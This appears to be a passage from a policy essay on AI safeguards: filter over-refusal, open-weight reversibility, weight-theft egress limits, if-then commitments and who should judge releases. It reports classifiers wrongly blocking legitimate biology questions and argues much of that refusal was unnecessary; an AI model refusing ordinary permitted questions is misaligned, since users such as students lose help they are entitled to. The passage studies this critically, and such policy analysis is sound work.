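When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions and would need "moderate" extra computing, but it gave no figure for either. OpenAI trained its models to give the general public only high-level answers on subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering when detailed instructions could be misused. An immunology student with an ordinary account would therefore get less help than the model could give.

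Later changes suggest that the inconvenience was not trivial. Claude Fable 5's filters wrongly blocked nearly seven times as many biology questions before Anthropic updated them in August 2026 as they did afterward. If the new filters stop attackers just as well, most of that inconvenience was unnecessary. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how many dangerous requests each version missed.

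Both companies planned exceptions for researchers they had vetted. These exceptions would help established laboratories, but would do less for a student or a scientist at a small institution that neither company knows. Those users may also be the least able to pay for an alternative.

### What can be undone

A developer can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model after a bad trial result, but nobody can recall published weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that publishing weights also brings research and commercial benefits, particularly to people with few resources. Delaying publication makes people wait longer for those benefits.

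To see when the delay is worth it, suppose an open model would bring benefits worth 0.5 units a month for 60 months, or 30 in all. It also has a 10% chance of doing 2 units of harm a month, or 120 in all. A seven-month trial would settle whether it does this harm.

- Publishing immediately has an expected value of 30 − 0.1 × 120 = 18.
- Waiting for the trial, and publishing only if the model is safe, gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 53 = about 24.

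Waiting is better here, but if the chance of harm were 1%, publishing immediately would be worth 28.8 and waiting only about 26. The two options are equal when the chance is about 4%. So even the argument from reversibility requires a rough estimate of the probability, though it is enough to know whether the chance of harm is above or below about 4%.

Hosting the same model would avoid most of this trade-off, because people could use it during the trial and the developer could limit any harm to about seven months. But hosting is only partly reversible, because tightening a filter does not take back what a user has already learned, and the developer can no more recall stolen weights than openly released ones. To guard against theft, ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and the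 limit were 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days, giving the company time to notice.

Laws also vary in how easily they can be reversed. A reporting requirement is easy to relax, but an industry that has reorganised itself around a licensing system may resist its removal.

### Building safeguards before they are needed

A developer can tighten its safeguards quickly only if it has already built them. In his essay for METR, Righetti distinguishes when to start developing a safeguard from when it has to work reliably. The classifiers that block questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a trial takes seven months to produce results and the developer then needs six months to build a classifier, users have access to the model without that safeguard for 13 months. If the classifier is already built, the developer can switch it on after seven.

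Righetti also expects early use to make safeguards less disruptive, because developers can find and fix the cases in which a model wrongly refuses a scientist. Both companies had acted on similar reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted practice with ASL-3 before it was certain the standard was needed, and OpenAI had tried early versions of its safeguards on o3, which it considered below the threshold.

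Preparation is easier to justify on weak evidence than permanent restrictions are. A developer can build a filter, test it on a small share of traffic and leave it off. The main argument against this is that the work may be wasted if the danger never appears, but that is a much smaller loss than blocking useful answers for years.

### A rule stated in advance

Righetti recommends deciding beforehand which results would trigger the use of a safeguard. Such policies are known as if-then commitments, because the developer commits to taking a certain step if a test gives a certain result. Like forecasts registered before a trial, these commitments make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

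The wording of the trigger matters a great deal. The table applies three possible triggers to Active Site's main result.

| Safeguards go on if the trial... | Active Site's result | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| finds a statistically significant gain | P = 0.76 | No |
| observes a gain of at least 15 percentage points | A loss of 1.4 points | No |
| can't rule out a gain of 5 points | Interval reaches a gain of 6.9 points | Yes |

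Fifteen points is Righetti's example of a larger effect that would matter for policy, while the 5-point figure is invented. The first trigger gives developers a reason to run small trials, which seldom find anything significant. The third gives them a reason to run large trials, because only a precise result can rule out a modest gain. That trigger would suit a hosted model with cheap safeguards, but it would be a harsh standard for banning a product by law.

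The rule also has to name a judge. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders assesses the risk and advises management, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These people know the model best, but their company loses money if they delay its release. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. An outside panel could do this if it saw the full results and had no financial interest in the release.

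Whoever writes a rule shouldn't be able to change it quietly when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" because an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Companies need to revise their rules as they learn more, but they could publish their reasons and apply each revision only to later models, so that no company changes the test for a model it is about to release.

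Finally, the rule needs an expiry date. A trial that finds little uplift might clear the model it tested, and any model that scores no higher on agreed written tests. This clearance would last only 12 months, because users' skills and tools improve. If nobody has run a new trial by then, a developer could switch the safeguards on until someone does, which would give it a reason to pay for the trial. For a burdensome legal restriction, the opposite default makes more sense. The restriction would lapse on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it, and they would have to explain what the new evidence had shown.
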